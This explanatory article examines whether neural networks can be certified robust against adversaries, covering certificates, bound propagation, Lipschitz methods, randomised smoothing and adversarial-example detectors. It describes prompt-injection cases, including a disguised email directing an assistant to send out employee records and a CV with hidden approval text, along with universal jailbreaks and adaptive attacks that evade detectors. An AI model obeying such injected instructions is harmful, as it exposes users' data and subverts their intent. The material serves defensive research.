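# Can a deployed neural network be certified robust against an attacker with an unlimited budget?

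## What the claim says and which budget is unlimited

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. Neural networks sort images, transcribe speech and, in the form of large language models, write text. An attacker can often build an input that makes a network err, and that input may look ordinary to a person. Researchers call it an adversarial example, which in the broad sense means any input that an attacker has built or altered so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Many people conclude from this that an attacker with enough resources can manipulate any network, and that nobody can therefore certify one as robust. Whether they are right depends on which resource is unlimited and on what "certify" means.

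### An image classifier and its attacker

A hypothetical neural network classifies photographs of road signs. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. It scores each type of sign and returns the type with the highest score. An attacker starts with an unaltered photograph of a stop sign, which the network labels correctly, and looks for a slightly different photograph that it labels as a speed limit sign.

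"Slightly" is usually measured by a norm of the difference between the two images, $\|x - x'\|_p$, where $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the altered one. With $p = 2$ this is the straight-line distance across all 3,072 values; with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single value. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) formulates the attack as the optimisation problem of finding the permissible image nearest to $x$ that receives a different answer. Attackers approximate the solution with much the same gradient descent that developers use in training, but they repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the error instead of adjusting the weights to lower it. Adversarial examples are so easy to construct because this method is so similar to ordinary training.

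Judging such an attack requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Suppose this attacker may shift each colour value up or down by at most 8 of its 256 levels. The images within this limit form the perturbation set, the inputs that the attacker may submit in place of the clean one. Each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 settings, so the set holds up to $17^{3072}$ images, or roughly 1 followed by 3,780 zeros.

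The threat model also specifies the attacker's access, or how much of the model they can see. An attacker who has the weights can directly compute which way to change each pixel. One who sees only the scores has to estimate the direction from many trial inputs, and one who sees only the final label has even less information.

Defenders can try to make the network itself harder to fool, or they can put a detector in front of it to recognise and reject adversarial inputs. Cullen and colleagues describe the history of the first approach as a game of cat and mouse. Early attacks altered the image in a single step, and researchers countered them by training networks on adversarial examples. Attackers then began using several steps. Researchers responded with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened scores of a first, but attackers broke that too. An attacker needs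 only one weakness that the defender hasn't fixed, and much of the pessimism about robustness comes from watching attackers find one.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and may add separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model give help it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many such requests. Xander Davies leads attacks of this kind at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, rather than a single toxic remark (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*).

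The person who writes a jailbreak is the model's own user. In a prompt injection the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as one in which a third party misleads the model by planting malicious instructions in the conversation. The planting can be very simple. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the case of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, which publishes him under that name.)

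Other injections look like routine work messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that is disguised as a follow-up on restructuring plans. Among ordinary action items, the email gives the reader's AI assistant "full authorization" to retrieve employee records and tells it to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the email worked half the time against ChatGPT when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

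David C's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by using parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and computes only a likely next token. Developers can train a model to favour the instruction, or mark the CV as data, but in his view they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

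A second difference from the road signs is that an attacker can write anything in a malicious email, whereas the altered photograph had to stay within 8 levels of a clean one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and arbitrary web pages among the places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions, and calls the whole "effectively unbounded". There is no natural notion of a small change to limit the perturbation set here.

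### The argument and the people who make it

Set out in steps, the common argument runs as follows.

1. Adversarial examples exist for neural networks.
2. They are hard to detect, so a defender cannot simply filter them out.
3. An attacker with enough resources will find one.
4. Therefore nobody can certify a deployed neural network as robust.

People with good reason to know have made statements close to the first three steps. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said of his team, "we still have jailbroken every model we've tried to test". The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports universal jailbreaks in every system tested, though experts now need more time to find them in some models. The institute has evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023, with experts who worked alongside several of the developers. These results are strong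 evidence about the models of those two years, but they are still a record of tests, and Davies presents them that way. He expects attacks to grow more complex and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it", which is a forecast about the effort of attackers and defenders.

Claims about prompt injection are more general and more hedged. In the same month, David C wrote that it "may never be totally mitigated" the way the database attack can be, and he advised buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims to stop it. Two weeks later, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", compared it with scams and social engineering, and said that its nature makes deterministic security guarantees "challenging". OpenAI's admission carries some weight because a company has little commercial reason to volunteer this about its own product.

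Later statements take the same position. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that recognising a fully developed injection is "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the necessary context. This is one of the clearest published statements of step 2. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, which was to sandbox autonomous agents, oversee them and restrict their access.

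None of these people asserts step 4. They are talking about language models, whose attackers may write anything, and they make no claim about a classifier facing an attacker who can shift each pixel by up to 8 levels. Even Cullen and colleagues, who study classifiers and criticize certificates severely, accept that a certificate holds whatever attack the adversary chooses. They think today's certificates may amount to "more security theater than actual security", but their complaint is that people take a certificate to guarantee more than it does.

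### Three things an attacker can have more of

The argument's move from step 3 to step 4 depends on the word "resources", which covers several things. The perturbation budget is the size of the perturbation set, often a maximum distance from the clean input. The search budget is what the attacker uses to search that set: computation, queries to the model, time, money and skill. Access to the model is a third resource, which can range from seeing only its output labels to holding its weights, regardless of how much time the attacker has.

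A certificate is a proof, sometimes with a stated error probability, that the output stays the same over a whole perturbation set. If $A(x)$ is the set around a clean input $x$, and $F$ is the function from inputs to answers, then the certificate is a proof that

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x).$$

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input whose output can be changed within the set. Suppose the attacker of the road signs has an unlimited search budget and can try all $17^{3072}$ images, which no physical computer could do. If the certificate for the stop sign comes from a sound method, the attacker will still find no adversarial example, because the set contains none.

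So step 3 is true only where an adversarial example exists within the attacker's reach. Step 4 would follow only if the first step made the much stronger claim that every perturbation set contains an adversarial example. That claim is false. A standard network's scores vary continuously with the input, so if one score is strictly higher than the rest, it stays highest within some region around the input, though that region may be tiny. The open questions are how large the region is and whether anyone can prove its size. Showing that no network has regions of a useful size would require a proof about all classifiers, which examples of broken models cannot provide.

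Testing a network by attacking it gives a different kind of evidence. The tester picks a perturbation set, runs specific attacks with a set amount of time and access, and reports how many succeeded. If none did, the result shows only that those attacks failed under those conditions, and a longer or better search may still succeed.

| | Certificate | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | Fixed: the proof covers one named set | Fixed: the tester chooses the set |
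| Search budget | Not fixed: the proof holds for any amount of search | Fixed: whatever the tester spent |
| Access | Not fixed: the proof holds even if the attacker reads the weights, provided nobody alters them | Fixed: whatever the tester could see |

Publishing a network's weights leaves its certificate intact, because reading them does not change the function. Changing the weights produces a different function, which the proof does not cover. Davies reports much less progress on safeguards for models whose weights attackers can manipulate directly, because those attackers can remove the safeguards.

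An attacker with an unlimited perturbation budget can submit any image. They can replace the stop sign with a photograph of a speed limit sign, and the network will change its answer, as it should. Any classifier that can give two different answers is "breakable" in this sense, so the sweeping claim is true but trivial. A certificate is useful only because it specifies a limit on the perturbation.

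### Why robustness alone is trivial

A classifier that labels every image "stop sign" is robust even under an unlimited perturbation budget, but it is useless. No attacker can change its output, so a sound method can certify it over the set of all images. Cullen and colleagues use a randomised version that gives the same class, with the same expected score of 0.75, at every input. Every point receives a certificate, but accuracy is low.

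The example works because a certificate does not require the answer to be right. A network that mistakes a dirty stop sign for a speed limit may have a certificate for that mistake, and the proof then guarantees that small changes will not correct it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate of a stated radius. The radius is the distance from the clean input that the proof covers. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs, 100 for each of ten types of sign. The constant classifier has certificates for all 1,000 but classifies only 100 correctly, so its certified accuracy is 10% at any radius. A network that classifies 900 correctly and has certificates of the stated radius for 600 of those scores 60%, and it is the better network even though it has fewer certificates.

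A language model can be robust in the same trivial way as a constant classifier. A model that refuses every request is immune to jailbreaks, and an assistant that ignores the contents of every email is immune to injections by email but cannot summarise the inbox. A claim that such a system is robust means little without a measure of how well it does its job.

### A certificate and an approval

Outside this research, "certified" usually means that an institution has examined and approved a product, a process or a firm. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a non-profit body in the security industry, has launched a standard and an accreditation for companies that test systems built on language models. The scheme covers the testers' methods and competence, and a test by an accredited firm doesn't prove anything about a model's outputs. David C ties his advice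 on prompt injection to a baseline security standard for AI systems from ETSI, a European standards body. An organisation could follow that advice, which includes staff training, careful design and monitoring, without holding a mathematical certificate.

A regulator can also reject a product that has a valid proof. A developer might prove that a road-sign classifier keeps its answer under every change of up to 8 levels, but the classifier might misread too many clean signs, or the likely attacker might put stickers on the sign instead of altering pixel values. Whoever approves the product has to judge which attackers matter and how much risk to accept. The proof shows only that no input in a stated set changes the answer, which holds even against an attacker who can search forever.

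## How a robustness certificate is computed and what it states

No computer can check all $17^{3072}$ alterations of the hypothetical stop sign, so a certificate needs an argument that covers the whole set at once. Exact arguments exist, but they take too much computation for large networks. Practical methods certify a smaller radius than the true one, and some also have a small chance of error.

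### Exact verification

Many of the networks in this research use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Otherwise they only multiply by weights and add. If someone fixes which ReLUs pass their input on and which return zero, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find the worst permitted image. But each ReLU that the attacker can switch within the perturbation set doubles the number of cases, so 50 of them give up to $2^{50}$, or about a million billion. Solvers can rule out many cases without checking each one, but there is no guarantee that they will rule out enough.

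A complete verifier always returns either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this task is NP-complete for general ReLU networks, as Leino (2023) notes in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*. No known method runs in manageable time on every such network as the networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, say exact methods can handle networks with at most about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual neurons), and even those networks needed a form of training that made them less capable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, still think NP-completeness rules out real-time use on a network of interesting size.

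This result applies to the worst-case network, but a developer can choose to train one that is easier to prove robust. Developers can also use a sound but incomplete method, which may return "unknown" for an input that is in fact robust. The defender then loses a valid certificate, but an attacker gains nothing because the input still has no adversarial example.

### Bound propagation

In bound propagation, a program follows ranges of values through the network instead of single values. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the program starts with the range of values the attacker can give each pixel, works out the range of every neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it has ranges for the scores. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the aim as a sound lower bound on the correct label's score minus each other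 label's score. If all these bounds are positive, no permitted image changes the answer.

The rule for one layer is short. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes each range as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ then produces

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with all its minus signs removed. A ReLU is simpler still, because the program applies it to the two ends of the range.

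A toy network with two neurons shows both the method and its weakness. Its input is the brightness $x$ of a single pixel, between 0 and 1, and it computes

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad s = A + B - 0.9.$$

The network outputs "stop sign" whenever $s$ is positive. For any brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, $A$ equals $x$ and $B$ equals $1-x$, so $s$ is always 0.1 and no attacker can change the output.

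Suppose the clean pixel has brightness 0.5 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1 in either direction. $A$ and $B$ then each range from 0.4 to 0.6. Computing $s$ from the two lower ends and then from the two upper ends gives a range of −0.1 to 0.3. Since this range includes negative numbers, the method cannot certify the pixel. But $s$ could reach −0.1 only if $A$ and $B$ were both 0.4, which would require the pixel to have brightness 0.4 and 0.6 at once. Interval arithmetic allows this because it keeps each neuron's range and discards the connection between the neurons. If the attacker may change the pixel by only 0.04, the range for $s$ is 0.02 to 0.18 and the method certifies the pixel. The method certifies any change smaller than 0.05, although the network is robust to every change from black to white.

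The error can grow with depth. For example, a layer might replace two values with their sum and their difference, with offsets large enough to keep every ReLU active. Two such layers double the original values, because half of the terms cancel. Interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation, so it makes each range four times as wide instead of twice. After ten such layers, the computed ranges are 32 times too wide.

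Tighter methods keep some of the connections between values that interval propagation discards. A program that stores $A = x$ and $B = 1 - x$ as formulas can add them, cancel $x$ and find that $s$ is exactly 0.1. This becomes harder when a ReLU's input range includes both negative and positive numbers, because no single straight line then describes its output. The tighter methods enclose the bent line of the ReLU in a triangle, whereas interval propagation uses a larger box. Cullen and colleagues report that bound propagation still takes too much time and memory to be feasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data.

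Bound propagation gives a deterministic proof, with no probability of error if the arithmetic is exact. It suits small and medium-sized networks whose training has kept the ranges narrow, and threat models that limit each pixel value separately, as in the road-sign example. It works poorly on networks not trained for it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, note that for naturally trained networks, verifiers can certify only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

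Mirman and his co-authors also proved that training cannot remove the looseness entirely. Their main theorem uses just three points on a line. For any ReLU network that classifies these points, whatever its depth or shape, there is a valid robustness requirement over them that interval analysis cannot prove. They obtained a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, using points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, so that a perfect classifier could tolerate any change smaller than 1. For any chosen radius below 1, if there are enough of these points, interval analysis cannot prove any one-hidden-layer network robust at that radius. One-hidden-layer networks that are robust on these points always exist, so the failure lies in the method of proof.

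Mirman and colleagues offer these theorems as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks, but the theorems explain it only partly. The three-point theorem requires proofs up to the largest possible radius, so a network that intervals can certify at a slightly smaller radius may still exist. Earlier work that they cite also established an interval version of the classical theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function. Their theorems therefore rule out perfect interval certificates but don't settle how much accuracy networks must lose on real photographs to be certified with intervals.

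### Lipschitz bounds

Instead of tracking ranges, a developer can limit how fast the scores are able to change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $L \times d$. Suppose a network has a known constant $L$ for straight-line distance, and its highest score exceeds the next highest by a margin $M$. Then Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

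$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

If the road-sign network has $L = 1$ and scores the photograph 4.0 for "stop sign" and 2.5 for "speed limit", the margin is 1.5 and the radius is $1.5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.06. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers the "stop sign" score by 0.75 and raises the "speed limit" score by 0.75. That is a distance of about 1.06 in the space of scores.

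The proof adds almost no computation when the classifier is in use. The network already computes its scores to answer, so a single run gives both the answer and the radius, and the certificate is deterministic.

Almost every standard network has a Lipschitz constant $L$, but *LiST* (2026) points out that computing its exact value is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a safe upper bound, but it is often too loose to be useful. With ten layers of constant 2, the product is 1,024, and the margin of 1.5 then certifies a radius of only 0.001. The network's true constant might be far smaller, because the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

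Developers avoid this by building each layer with a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. The constant of a linear layer is the most that its weight matrix can stretch any input. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect without stretching, so their constant is exactly 1. Training can penalise departures from orthogonality, but this makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Alternatively, developers can compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that always yields a matrix with a constant of at most 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) adjust the weights only within the set of orthogonal matrices and replace the usual image filters with operations that shift parts of the image sideways, up or down. This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had 32 million or fewer.

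A small constant is not enough to make the radius large. Training must also produce large margins, which can be difficult when the network is never allowed to amplify a change in its input. *LiST* argues that fixing the constant at 1 often limits what the network can express and keeps the margins too small to certify.

Leino identifies another source of loss. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at corners. Where $d$ flat pieces meet at right angles, a Lipschitz method can certify no point in the cube that sits just opposite the corner and has sides as long as the radius to be certified. The only vulnerable points in that cube are those within the radius of the corner. In two dimensions they make up 79% of the square, so the method rejects few robust points. By Leino's formula, the share falls to about 0.25% in ten dimensions, so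 nearly every point that the method rejects in the cube is robust. Leino also proved that the loss is avoidable in principle. Any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce can also be produced by a function whose robust points a Lipschitz bound identifies exactly, but a piecewise-linear network generally cannot represent that function.

Lipschitz certificates suit image classifiers designed for them from the first layer, but not transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply parts of the input by other parts, so the weights applied to the input depend on the input itself, and no fixed constant limits how quickly the output can change. Researchers have built modified attention layers that do have such a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional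 networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier from the one the developer trained. The method of Cohen et al. takes any base classifier, adds random noise to many copies of the input, and uses the base classifier to label each copy. The new "smoothed" classifier returns the label that would be most common if the number of copies were infinite.

In the road-sign example, pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the method adds noise, an independent random number, to each of the 3,072 values. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, which the developer chooses. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise moves the photograph a distance of about 28, many times further than any attack the method can certify against. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes drown out the small adversarial one.

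The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on the clean photograph and one centred on the attacker's. If the attacker has moved the photograph only slightly, the clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot differ much. Suppose the base classifier labels a share $p$ of the first cloud "stop sign". Among all base classifiers with that share, the one that loses most votes when the cloud moves has a single flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length $\|\delta\|$, even this worst case keeps a share of

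$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. "Stop sign" still wins as long as this share exceeds one half, which is true for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius about 1.16. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance of 0.5, "stop sign" keeps at least about 91% of the vote. At a distance of 1.0 it keeps at least about 63%, and at 1.16 the guarantee ends. Nobody can improve the formula without learning more about the base classifier, because Cohen et al. proved that for any change larger than the radius, some base classifier with the same vote shares would produce a different answer.

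A radius of 1.16 is too small to cover every change available to the attacker in the road-sign example, who may shift each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 levels moves the photograph a distance of 1.74. The certificate covers every image in which no value moves by more than 5 levels. Covering shifts of up to 8 levels at the same $\sigma$ would require $p$ to be at least 0.99975.

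**The confidence bound.** Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. The defender first uses a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, to guess which label will win, then counts that label's votes in a much larger fresh batch. Suppose 99,100 copies out of 100,000 receive the label "stop sign". The true share might be slightly lower, so the defender calculates a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true share in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of such experiments. With $\alpha = 0.001$ the bound is about 0.990, and the defender uses that figure for $p$.

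The certificate then states that the smoothed classifier classifies every image within a distance of 1.16 as a stop sign, and that the procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This chance of error comes from the defender's sampling, so a longer search by the attacker does not raise it. But a defender who certifies 10,000 photographs this way should allow for up to about ten false certificates on average.

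**The defender's own computation.** Sampling also limits the radius. If all $n$ noisy copies agree, the strongest available conclusion is that $p$ is at least $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the largest radius that the defender can certify is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the largest radius that can be certified is about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Even a constant classifier, whose output no attacker can change, gets no larger certificate. This limit comes entirely from the defender's computing budget, and the attacker's budget has no effect on it. Reaching $6\sigma$ would take about 7 billion copies, all in agreement. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen et al. needed 15 seconds to certify a 32-by-32 image with 100,000 copies, and 110 seconds for a larger photograph. At those speeds, a $6\sigma$ certificate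 would take about 12 days for the small image and three months for the large one.

Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and his co-authors got a prediction for a large photograph in 0.15 seconds, though the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The certificate applies to a vote over infinitely many copies, but a deployed system can only use a finite number. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the infinite vote nearly even, which forces the system to abstain much of the time.

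Smoothing makes no assumption about the base classifier's architecture, so it is the natural choice for large networks not designed for certification. The base classifier must recognise very noisy images, which ordinary training does not teach, so developers either train it on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. The choice of $\sigma$ is a compromise between two extremes. With no noise, the smoothed classifier is identical to the original, and as the noise grows without limit, it becomes a constant function (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026, *Lecture 17*).

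### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually compare certificates on two public image collections. CIFAR-10 has small images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing on ImageNet scores 0.1%. Among Lipschitz methods, Hu and his co-authors report the highest results in their comparisons on both collections, except at the largest radius on CIFAR-10 without extra training images. Among smoothing methods, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the best ImageNet figures. Its method places an image-generating model in front of the classifier as a denoiser, searches for the noise that most confuses the classifier after denoising, and trains the classifier on the results.

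All the radii below are straight-line ($\ell_2$) distances with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Images and method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at each radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 68.6% at 0.28; 55.8% at 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 75.2% | 69.6% at 0.25; 62.8% at 0.5; 46.6% at 1.0 |
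| ImageNet, Lipschitz, trained for a small radius (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
| ImageNet, Lipschitz, trained for a larger radius (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1.0 |
| ImageNet, smoothing, $\sigma = 0.5$ (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 74% at 0.5; 64% at 1.0; 56% at 1.5 |
| ImageNet, smoothing, $\sigma = 1.0$ (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68% | 40% at 2.0; 29% at 3.0 |

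The Lipschitz network is much more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, but smoothing certifies more of them at larger radii. On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead, with 64% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 compared with 22.4% for the Lipschitz network. Cohen et al. achieved 37% at that radius in 2019.

The ImageNet figures for smoothing come from only 100 photographs, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Sampling error alone could move the 64% by about nine points either way. That is too little to close the gap with the Lipschitz network, but it makes small differences between smoothing methods uncertain. For CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and co-authors gave every smoothing method the same fairly small base classifier, so 62.8% at radius 0.5 is probably not the most that smoothing can achieve. An older method in the same comparison, from 2019, reached 63.4% at that radius.

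These radii are small. At the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224, an attacker who changes every colour value by one level out of 256 moves the photograph by more than 1.0, which is outside the certificate. A radius of 1.0 would cover a change of 8 levels to 1,000 pixels, or a change of one pixel from black to white. An attack that spreads a faint change over the whole photograph can therefore fall outside a certificate that covers a more visible change to a small part of it.

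The choice of norm can mislead in the same way. Papers often write the smallest Lipschitz radius, 0.14, as 36/255, and the limit of 8 levels per pixel value as 8/255. The 8/255 limit allows a larger total change despite being the smaller number, because it applies to every pixel value at once. On a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a straight-line distance of up to 1.74, about twelve times the Lipschitz radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 for the 8/255 limit. It compares other certified networks at limits of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on larger datasets.

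A certified accuracy is also only a lower limit on how robust a network is. Some of the images without certificates may be robust too, but the method could not prove it. An attack test supplies an upper limit, because an image that an attack has flipped is certainly not robust. In the notation of *LiST*, which calls the two measured figures certified robust accuracy (CRA) and empirical robust accuracy (ERA), with the true robust accuracy (RA) between them,

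$$\mathrm{CRA}_\varepsilon \le \mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon \le \mathrm{ERA}_\varepsilon.$$

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, ranks models by accuracy under a standard set of attacks, so its scores are upper limits on true robust accuracy. The true figure is guaranteed to lie between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack only when all three describe the same model, norm and radius. For example, if a classifier has a certified accuracy of 55% and an accuracy of 70% under attack at the same radius, its true robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%. For the 15% of images that withstood the attack but were not certified, either the attack missed an adversarial example or the certification method failed to prove that there was none.

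## Whether hard-to-detect adversarial examples rule out a certificate

A certificate does not depend on detecting adversarial examples, because a certified classifier can label an altered photograph correctly without detecting the alteration. There is good evidence for the second step of the common argument, that adversarial examples are hard to detect, but this does not rule out a certificate.

### Ten broken detectors

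By 2017, researchers had repeatedly failed to build networks that classify adversarial examples correctly, and several groups tried to detect those examples instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examines ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Three used a neural network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. Most of the others ran statistical tests on the pixels or on values inside the classifier, and two checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same under blurring or random disturbance.

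Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. One did not know a detector was present, one knew everything about it, including its weights, and one knew its design and training method but not its weights. They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

Six of the ten detectors performed significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. One caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks on CIFAR-10 but only 81% of those from a stronger attack, and it also wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

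To model the fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as a single network with one extra label, "adversarial". They used gradient descent to find a small change that produced the wrong label they wanted and avoided the extra one. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against a particular defence. One detector had caught 98.5% of attacks on digits when the attacker did not take it into account. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only 10%.

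Another detector relied on a quirk of MNIST images, whose border pixels are almost always exactly zero until a typical attack changes them slightly. An attacker can avoid this detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the detector found no difference between clean and adversarial images.

None of the ten detectors withstood the informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The most resistant one ran the classifier many times with random neurons switched off and flagged any image whose classification varied. The first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner then rewrote the attack's objective and reached 98% success. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be five times as large as without the detector, but they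 were still invisible to a person. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, they would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

These experiments tested ten early detector designs. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no *known* intrinsic property separates adversarial images from natural ones, which leaves open whether a better detector could find one. There are proofs that no efficient detector can succeed for certain filters and planted backdoors, but they depend on cryptographic assumptions.

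### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that letting a model flag an adversarial input, instead of requiring it to classify the input correctly, at most doubles the size of the perturbations it can withstand, if the defender has unlimited computation.

In his proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. A detector that rejects everything is not robust, because it never labels the clean image.

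Suppose the road-sign system has a detector that is robust to changes of up to 8 levels per colour value in an image of a stop sign. Tramèr's construction turns it into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust to changes of up to 4 levels. The classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have changed by up to 4 levels per colour value, and proceeds as follows.

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label.
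2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all the images within 4 levels of $\hat{x}$ for any image that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

The search always has something to find, because the clean photograph lies within 4 levels of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x''$ first, but that image is also close to the clean one. By the triangle inequality,

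$$d(x, x'') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x'') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

Within distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean photograph, the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly, so the label of $x''$ is "stop sign". Tramèr compares this to the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

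The search is difficult because up to $9^{3072}$ images, or roughly 1 followed by 2,930 zeros, lie within 4 levels of $\hat{x}$. Gradient descent may find an accepted image quickly, but there is no general guarantee of this when the detector is a neural network. In the worst case, the detector accepts the clean photograph and rejects every other image near it, so the search has to find that exact photograph.

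Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published claims were plausible. For each of 14 detectors, he calculated how robust a classifier the reported results implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than any that researchers had built. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a straight-line distance of 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30% at that distance.

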